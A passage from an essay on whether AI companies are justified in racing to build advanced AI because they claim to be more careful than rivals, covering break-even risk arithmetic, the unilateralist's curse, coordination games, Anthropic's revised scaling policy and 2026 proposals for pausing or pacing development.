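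The formula can be used to compare the two strategies, again with invented numbers. The company at the frontier had a 25% chance of leading and two points of influence, for a total gain of four points. If staying a little behind cut its chance of leading to 5% and its influence to one point, its gain would fall to about 1.5 points. Staying behind would be the better choice if it reduced *d* by more than about 2.5 points. Critics of Anthropic think the reduction would be that large, and that a slightly weaker model could still pay for the company's research. Anthropic's defenders think the loss of influence would be much larger.

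### Why *d* is hard to measure

Settling that disagreement would require an estimate of *d*, which nobody has. Estimating *d* would require knowing how fast the field would have moved without the company, which nobody can observe. Companies also release models for several reasons at once, as the two accounts of ChatGPT show. The people who know which reason mattered most are usually executives at rival companies, who gain nothing by admitting that they acted out of fear of a competitor.

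Even a good estimate in months would have to be converted to *d*, which is an amount of risk. Gan's model allows a rough conversion. Finishing a month sooner adds about two percentage points of risk in the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 1.3 in a milder scenario with a 25% chance. At 1.3 points a month, the first example's gain of 2.5 points would outweigh the added risk only if the company sped up the field by less than two months, or about three months with influence included.

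Those figures apply to a period in which AI is already automating its own development. A month lost in 2022 might have mattered less, because researchers could learn little from such weak models about controlling later ones. It might also have mattered more, if governments would have used the time to write laws. Gan also notes that delay reduces risk only if people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learn nothing, a slower race leaves everyone exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and *d* could be negative.

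Finally, the answer depends on when someone asks. Most of the speedup from Anthropic's entry into the field has already happened, and leaving now would not reverse it. The company can therefore fail the test for entering but pass the test for staying, because the second test counts only the speedup it has yet to cause.

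## Does the argument license every company?

A company has to estimate most of the numbers in the break-even test for itself, including how careful it is. Hardly anyone starts an AI company believing it will be more reckless than its rivals. If a founder's own estimate is enough, the responsible-incumbent argument permits every company to take part, even the careless ones it is supposed to keep from leading. Critics can point out that the people behind five AI ventures have given some version of this argument in ten years.

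### From OpenAI to Microsoft

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. According to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing it. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American atomic bomb programme, with a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

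Altman went from the replacement premise to his conclusion in two sentences and didn't explain there why Google would be a bad winner. Musk, however, feared DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He worried that Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, "could create an AGI dictatorship". Like Amodei on China, he worried more about a rival using AI to dominate than about it being careless.

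In November 2015, a month before OpenAI opened, Altman told Musk, in an email OpenAI later published, that its bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He planned a board of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Musk and Sutskever have both since started rival AI companies.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic. In October 2026 he restated their reason in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints: by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a pause. He said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. Hagy (2023) observed in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and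 that each was racing the other to build a superintelligence that served human interests.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking priority over safety. Sutskever left the same year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to advance AI as fast as possible while making sure "our safety always remains ahead". Suleyman announced Microsoft's team in November 2025, promising capable systems that would keep humans in control.

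Altman first used the argument against a large, established company, and now Microsoft, another such company, is using a version of it. In 2015 Suleyman was working at DeepMind, which was owned by the company Altman wanted to beat.

Each of these ventures added a competitor to the field without replacing the rival that worried its founders. Google is still at the frontier, and so is OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders left.

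It is hard to say whether Altman was right about Google. In the July 2026 safety ratings, OpenAI scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which supports him a little. But Google might have moved more slowly if OpenAI had not existed, since most managers outside OpenAI held back until ChatGPT came out.

### Sincere and insincere companies

A company that cared only about money would have good reasons to use the argument, because it attracts researchers who worry about safety, reassures investors, and makes building a dangerous technology look like a public service. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter about Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, accuses the company of using "safety branding" in this way while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

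The signatories disagree about many other things. Nate Soares and the physicist Max Tegmark want to stop the race to superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to advance faster. Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded xAI. They probably couldn't agree on what a careful company would do, but people can accuse a company of hypocrisy without agreeing on that.

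Evidence from inside the companies suggests that the fear, at least, is real. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that his colleagues' warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers often tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to flatter the company. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

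But a company's sincerity about safety does little to show that the argument applies to it. The care premise concerns what a company does, and a sincere company with a mistaken theory of safety could do more damage than a cynical one with excellent engineers. Sincerity matters mostly because it helps predict how a company will behave when it is unobserved and caution would hurt its business.

Outsiders can learn whether a company is careful only from behaviour that a careless company would be unlikely to imitate. Suppose that half of all AI companies are careful. If they all say they are careful, hearing it from one of them leaves the probability that it is careful at 50%. But if four in five careful companies would delay their best model for several months to fix a safety problem, and only one in five careless companies would, then seeing a company do this should raise an observer's estimate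 to 80%.

Amodei tries to supply this kind of evidence with a list of costly decisions. He concedes that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. For some that isn't hard, since strict filters and detailed safety reports also build a reputation that attracts recruits. Holding back Mythos is better evidence, because a company that only wanted to win would have tried to keep its lead.

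### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every founder is sincere, the companies that exist may be the ones that most overrate themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing might help people defend against such a virus or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Soon everybody knows, despite his colleagues' caution, because one person was enough to reveal it.

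When any member of a group can start a project alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and optimists are more likely than others to have made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. If many people bid for a painting and each makes an honest but imperfect guess at its value, the highest guesser wins and has probably paid too much.

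In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* people sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and overestimates are as common as underestimates. If *F* is the chance that an error falls below a given size, one person correctly holds back from a harmful project with probability *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is

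1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

For a clearly harmful project with *V* = −1, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time. More people make the mistake much more likely:

| People able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Raising every estimate by half a unit to represent wishful thinking increases the chance for four people from 50% to 77%. AI founders have plenty of reasons for wishful thinking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was heading for a share sale that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

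The remedy resembles what sensible bidders do at auctions, where they bid less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious each person should be if harmful projects are as common as good ones. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. If four are able to act, the threshold rises to 1. With that higher threshold, the chance that one of the four starts the harmful project falls from 50% to about 9%, and there is still a 94% chance that someone starts a good project with a true value of 1.

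One of their historical examples is close to the AI case. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set Britain's bomb project going. Rotblat was a careful man, and he was acting on something like the replacement premise. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

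#### How well the model fits AI companies

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, which contradicts the care premise, so their model doesn't apply directly to the question of which company should build AI. It fits better when one company's decision would expose everyone to the same danger, such as letting an AI system redesign itself with little supervision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the model to AI in roughly this way, warning that the least cautious actor could determine the outcome.

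A version of the curse still applies when it matters who acts. Suppose that many groups consider starting an AI company, and each estimates how much safer its company would make the world. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Only the groups with high estimates start companies, so on average those groups will have overrated themselves, even if the groups as a whole were unbiased. A founder therefore has to ask how careful the company is likely to be, given that other well-informed people considered starting one and decided not to.

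Those people are easy to forget because no company represents them. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar problem with letting a group vote on a risky project. If only those able to carry out the project may vote, the vote leaves out people who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. An agreement among frontier companies on how fast to develop AI would have this flaw unless governments or other outsiders took part.

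The curse also affects attempts to stop. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a plan needs everyone in a group, any member can spoil it, so whoever is most pessimistic about the plan decides. A voluntary pause that works only if every frontier company joins would fail if a single company judged that the pause did more harm than good. A company confident in its own caution has the most reason to judge the pause harmful, since it would expect the pause to waste its lead.

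Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Racing to the Precipice*, agreed with the theory but asked how often it matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) pointed out that institutions catch many individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to detect them. He thought people should worry about the curse mainly when a project carries a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new, and he wrote that all three apply to future AI.

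Armstrong also argued that the curse matters more for giants like Microsoft and Google than for small companies. A giant can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it, so the company should not rely on its own first judgement. In the responsible-incumbent argument, Microsoft's size is a point in its favour, but on Armstrong's view it is a reason for Microsoft to doubt itself more.

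*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that lone actors have often been right. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Most of these examples do little to support the case for AI companies, because the mavericks' mistakes would have harmed mainly themselves or a few others. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

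### If every company follows the rule

Perhaps an AI company should judge its reasoning by what happens when everyone in its position reasons the same way. Glover's doubts about asking "what if everyone did that?" concerned a job that only one person can hold. But a new AI company joins the race without replacing an old one, so any danger it creates by hurrying the others adds to the danger created by earlier entrants.

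This example applies the break-even formula to invented numbers. With only the existing companies, the chance of disaster is 20%. Four newcomers each believe they would cut it to 10% if they led, and each has a one in four chance of leading, so each expects to lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But each also adds two points by making everyone hurry. Each therefore estimates that entering lowers the total risk by half a point, so all four enter.

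One of the four is now certain to lead, so the total risk is the average risk from the four possible leaders plus the eight points of danger they have added between them.

| Newcomers that really are more careful | Average risk from the leader | Danger added by the four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10% | 8 points | 18% |
| Three | 12.5% | 8 points | 20.5% |
| Two | 15% | 8 points | 23% |
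| One | 17.5% | 8 points | 25.5% |
| None | 20% | 8 points | 28% |

If all four companies are right that they are more careful, the risk falls slightly. If even one is wrong, the risk rises, and if two are wrong, it rises from 20% to 23%, though all four may have acted in good faith. With these numbers, a founder needs to be more than 80% sure of being more careful. The unilateralist's curse should make that confidence hard to reach.

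The table also shows that the argument, on its own terms, does not license every company, even when all of them are honest and accurate, because each careful entrant weakens the case for the next one. Suppose a fifth company joins four others that are equally careful. There is no careless leader left for it to displace, so it removes no danger and adds two percentage points, which takes the risk back to 20%. It could justify itself only by comparing itself with the field as it was before the other four arrived.

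The example depends on each entry adding the same amount of danger. If later entrants speed up the field less, as in Gan's main model, there is room for more mistakes. If the four companies added 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, two careful ones would leave the risk at exactly 20%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

Another feature of the reasoning is disturbing regardless of the numbers. The mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whichever of them caused it. When a competitor compares waiting with going ahead, the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so competitors race just as hard whether the disaster would be moderate or total.

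The cancellation is complete only if the danger is the same whoever builds the technology, and defenders of careful companies deny that it is. But something similar happens in the break-even formula, where making the disaster twice as bad doubles both the danger a company removes and the danger it adds. So someone who already accepts the argument will not change their mind on learning that a catastrophe would be much worse than they thought. This helps explain how people can make terrifying predictions about AI and keep building it.

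#### Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Investors face the same question on a smaller scale. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. In a comment thread about the company's history, he discussed the complaint that someone worried about AI should not invest in it. He thinks critics are usually wrong to suggest that AI would have come much more slowly without his money, since well-known founders have no trouble raising funds. He suspected that Anthropic could have raised the same amount elsewhere at a better valuation.

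Still, Tallinn called the complaint fair under functional decision theory. According to this theory, people should choose as though they were deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. An investor would then have to ask what happens if every investor who thinks like him puts money into AI companies, since all of them could reason that their own share makes no difference.

Tallinn contrasted himself with Wei Dai, a computer scientist and writer on decision theory, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he had not relied on functional decision theory and doubted that it applies to people. He argued that human decisions have so many different influences that there may be hardly anyone whose choices really correlate with one's own. He had refused because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased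 the danger, or let a financial interest bias his opinions.

If Dai is right, a company can't be blamed simply because others might reason as it does. But the four-company example describes what happens when several companies do enter, as several have, so it doesn't depend on decision theory.

Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. This way he has the most to give if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks the money is needed most. He agreed that the risk of signalling approval had given him pause, and that being able to point to investors who shared its concerns may have helped Anthropic's early recruiting. Ordinary venture capital would not have brought that benefit, so his reputation may have been harder to replace than his money.

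#### A different rule

Bostrom and colleagues discuss rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. On this view, the rule "build it if you think you would be more careful" has to be compared with rules such as "obey the relevant institutions" and "go ahead only if you expect that a majority of those able to act would agree". Their slogan for such rules is "comply in action, defy in thought". A founder could still believe that the company would be the safest in the world, and say so publicly, but not build until others agreed.

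In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. No researcher had to trust a rival's claim to be careful during the pause. But the microbiologists belonged to one profession and could find each other easily, while AI companies also have investors and foreign competitors to consider.

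### Letting outsiders check

Defenders have a good reply to the charge that any company could use the argument. Anyone who hits somebody can claim self-defence, and many who claim it are lying, but courts look at the evidence in each case rather than rejecting every claim. Likewise, if Anthropic really is more careful than the company that would replace it, it is no objection to Anthropic that xAI could say the same.

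Defendants in court don't rule on their own pleas, but nobody has appointed a judge for AI companies. The nearest substitutes are safety ratings and embedded evaluators, which do distinguish between companies to some extent. xAI, which was rated F, could hardly rely on the care premise. CA23, a severe critic of Anthropic, also grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

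Such checks work better on existing companies than on new ones. When OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, neither had models to test, so outsiders could judge only the founders' records and promises. Yet founding a company adds a competitor. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that it would release no product before superintelligence, which spares it the pressure to ship but leaves the public little to inspect. For a new company, the argument rests almost entirely on trust, and inspectors can only find out later whether that trust was justified.

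Inspecting companies for safety also doesn't settle how many of them there should be. Inspectors might confirm that five companies are all more careful than the developers that came before them, but the fifth would still add danger without displacing a careless one. A regulator could limit how many companies may train frontier models, or how fast they may do it.

### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

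Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2026 he described the executives' excuse as the claim that they can't stop the AI race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He doesn't settle whether the excuse works or whether being paid billions of dollars weakens it, but he argues that anyone who relies on it has a duty to change the circumstances.

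This duty is a better test of a company than its claims to be careful. A company that builds AI only because there is no better option should want one to appear, even though that would remove its reason for building. A company that merely finds the argument convenient will want the circumstances to stay as they are. Outsiders can look at what a company lobbies for and how openly its leaders describe the danger, without having to judge its engineering.

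Soares thinks Anthropic fails, mainly on candour. He writes that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's warning had not mainly been about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. Candour matters in practice because voters and politicians won't make sacrifices for restraint if the people who know most about the danger play it down.

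Amodei can reply that he has done more than most executives to change the circumstances. He has called for governments to slow the industry down and supported laws that his competitors resisted. But the leaked draft bill and the "second place" comment count against him, and the comment gives every rival a reason to race harder. Soares's standard requires a company to do everything in its power, so a mixed record fails it. By a more ordinary standard, Anthropic does better than most of its competitors, though that may be a low bar.

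The duty would also have applied to Altman in 2015. He asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, answered almost at once that nobody could, and turned to who should build it. If he had owed the world a serious effort to make stopping possible, he would have had to stay with the first question. The companies also add to the competitive pressure on one another. People at Anthropic cite OpenAI as one of their less careful rivals, and OpenAI has to keep up with Anthropic and other competitors.

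### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he thought that OpenAI staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

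On Coxon's account, Anthropic's belief in its own care makes it hurry, which is a stronger criticism than that companies overrate their care. A company that thinks its rivals are as good as itself can accept coming second, but one that is sure it is the safest has a moral reason as well as a commercial one to finish first. If that is right, a company's confidence in the care premise raises the danger that the speed premise has to outweigh.

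Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. So his resignation isn't evidence that Anthropic is careless now, and four months is a short time to judge a company. It is better evidence of how the staff reason, particularly since two of them supported parts of his account. Marks wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that it doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

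Hubinger's admission is a problem for the care premise. A company can be more careful than its rivals without knowing how to make superintelligence safe, but its extra care may then make much less difference than the example with 20% and 10% assumed. If nobody has a method that works, the gap between a careful leader and a careless one could be a percentage point or two, which would justify hardly any added speed. Hubinger still stayed at Anthropic, presumably because he thinks the work is more likely to produce a plan if he is there.

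Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Leaving is only one way for an individual to do the second. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs. Those who stay can press their employer from inside, whereas Glover's weapons scientist would have looked like a hypocrite for campaigning. But *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that a single resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, and few memos from current staff have reached that many.

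## When would a company that uses the argument stop?

Coxon's appeal for different conditions assumes that they are possible, which the no-better-option premise denies. The frontier companies could agree to slow down or stop together, although their defenders often present leading and quitting as the only choices.

AI companies could agree among themselves to hold back, Congress could pass a law that binds all the American companies, or governments could sign a treaty. Each arrangement could require a complete pause or only pacing, a deliberate slowdown that gives safety work time to keep up. A careful company's rivals would hold back too, so it would not be giving its place to a less careful one. Whether any of these arrangements would work depends first on whether the companies would stop if their rivals did.

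### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue building more capable AI. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both money and safety. A's payoff comes first.

| Company A | Company B | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Stops | Continues | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
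| Continues | Stops | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Continues | Continues | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by continuing, whatever company B does. If B stops, A gets 4 points by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. A promise from B to stop doesn't change A's choice. A penalty of more than one point for continuing would, because stopping would then be better in both cases.

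In the assurance game, a company that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4, because it wins the race but still faces the danger, and it would rather be safe than win. The other payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. A wants to do whatever B does. Let *p* be the chance that B stops. On average, stopping is worth 3*p* to A, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore stop if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than stopping.

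A company in an assurance game therefore needs to be confident that its rivals will stop, and it may need to be very confident. If A lost three points by stopping alone, instead of getting 0, *p* would have to be above 80%. Having more rivals also makes it harder to be confident that all of them will stop. If A has four rivals and each is 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is only 41%. Inspectors who could confirm that each company had stopped would help a great deal in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would help only if someone punished the companies they caught continuing.

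The companies' own statements describe an assurance game, in which a company would stop once its rivals had really stopped. Anthropic has said since June 2026 that it would support a pause if its main rivals joined, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that companies must coordinate because none will stop alone. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk exists in both games, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company would keep going even if its rivals stopped.

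Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, since it commits them to nothing and might persuade a rival to stop. People inside one company may also value the results differently. A worried researcher might put the payoff for continuing alone at 2 while a shareholder puts it at 4, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November. A company's binding commitments are better evidence than its stated preferences. A serious commitment would name a condition that outsiders could observe, have someone outside the company check it, and hold even if rivals continued, or at least specify what rivals would have to do.

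### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, came close to an unconditional promise to pause. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Levels. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to add stronger filters and better protection against theft before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

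Some people took Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's strongest promise. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. By this critic's account, the employees contrasted the policy with the vaguer assurances about not pushing the frontier and invited people to hold Anthropic to it.

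On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most on AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal such a model, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse it. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude and published reports.

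Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models exist.
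- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have gone against the policy's purpose. That counts in its favour, as does changing the rule before it had to break it. But the timing also shows that the promise lasted only until Anthropic could see that keeping it might require a large sacrifice.

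The policy's main justification is the responsible-incumbent argument. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet occurred.

An appendix sets out when rivals' behaviour would make Anthropic delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can do the same. The appendix requires no delay in the remaining case, where the race is close and at least one rival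 is careless. The responsible-incumbent argument is about that case, which is also the one that worries people most.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the policy's threshold, though METR may not have measured from the same starting point as the policy. Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to report more and, if it removed important information from the public report, to let an outside reviewer see the full version, but it would not require Anthropic to stop.

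Anthropic's policy makes the argument somewhat harder to use. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, must also approve the decision. Anthropic must then explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, which is roughly the duty Soares describes. Microsoft has published no equivalent rule.

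After complaints, the company clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it, which is a freedom any company has (version history, Anthropic 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

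### Calls to prepare for a pause

In June 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, the company published research on AI that builds its own successors. Axios called Anthropic the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's requirement that several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same conditions. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) interpreted this as a pause mainly involving the United States and China, under rules that everyone could verify.

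Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause, but Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. Anthropic named no level of capability at which the pause should begin and no body to run it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and said Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race can't slow down.

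The employees of frontier companies who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement on 28 July wanted to deal with part of that complexity in advance. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In the terms of the assurance game, they asked for ways to make each company more confident that the others had stopped.

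In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day. He also reprinted an estimate of where most of them came from, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz named no prominent signatory from Microsoft and noted that SpaceX's AI division was missing.

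Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, emphasised that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. This probably explains why so many people could sign, because someone who thought a slowdown was years away, or might never be necessary, could still want the option of one. Soares thought the wording far too mild. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could provide. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement understated the danger but thought that so many employees would not have signed a much stronger one.

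### Amodei's three steps and antitrust law

In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so even the full plan contains no promise to stop.

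He also answered the objection that nobody would know how to use the extra time from a slowdown. He thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, agreed restraint is more useful now than when Anthropic began, and a company that once had no better option may now have one.

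ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports which international agreements Amodei considers most feasible. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, followed by common testing of models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder, though he argued that a country gives up little by going "only somewhat fast" instead of extremely fast. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other.

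American antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree on limits among themselves. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements tend to raise prices, and a pact to hold back new models could be seen as one. Good motives may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wrote that they would need government support. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the same obstacle when he signed the July statement.

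Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also impose the limits itself, which would avoid the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. Altman accepted this in September, when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. So antitrust law helps explain why companies have no private agreement, but it doesn't explain well why a company hasn't taken steps it could take alone.

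### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Basu does not name Microsoft among the signatories.

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". He reported no condition under which a company would have to stop and no penalty for ignoring the accord. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that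 the companies were accepting responsibility.

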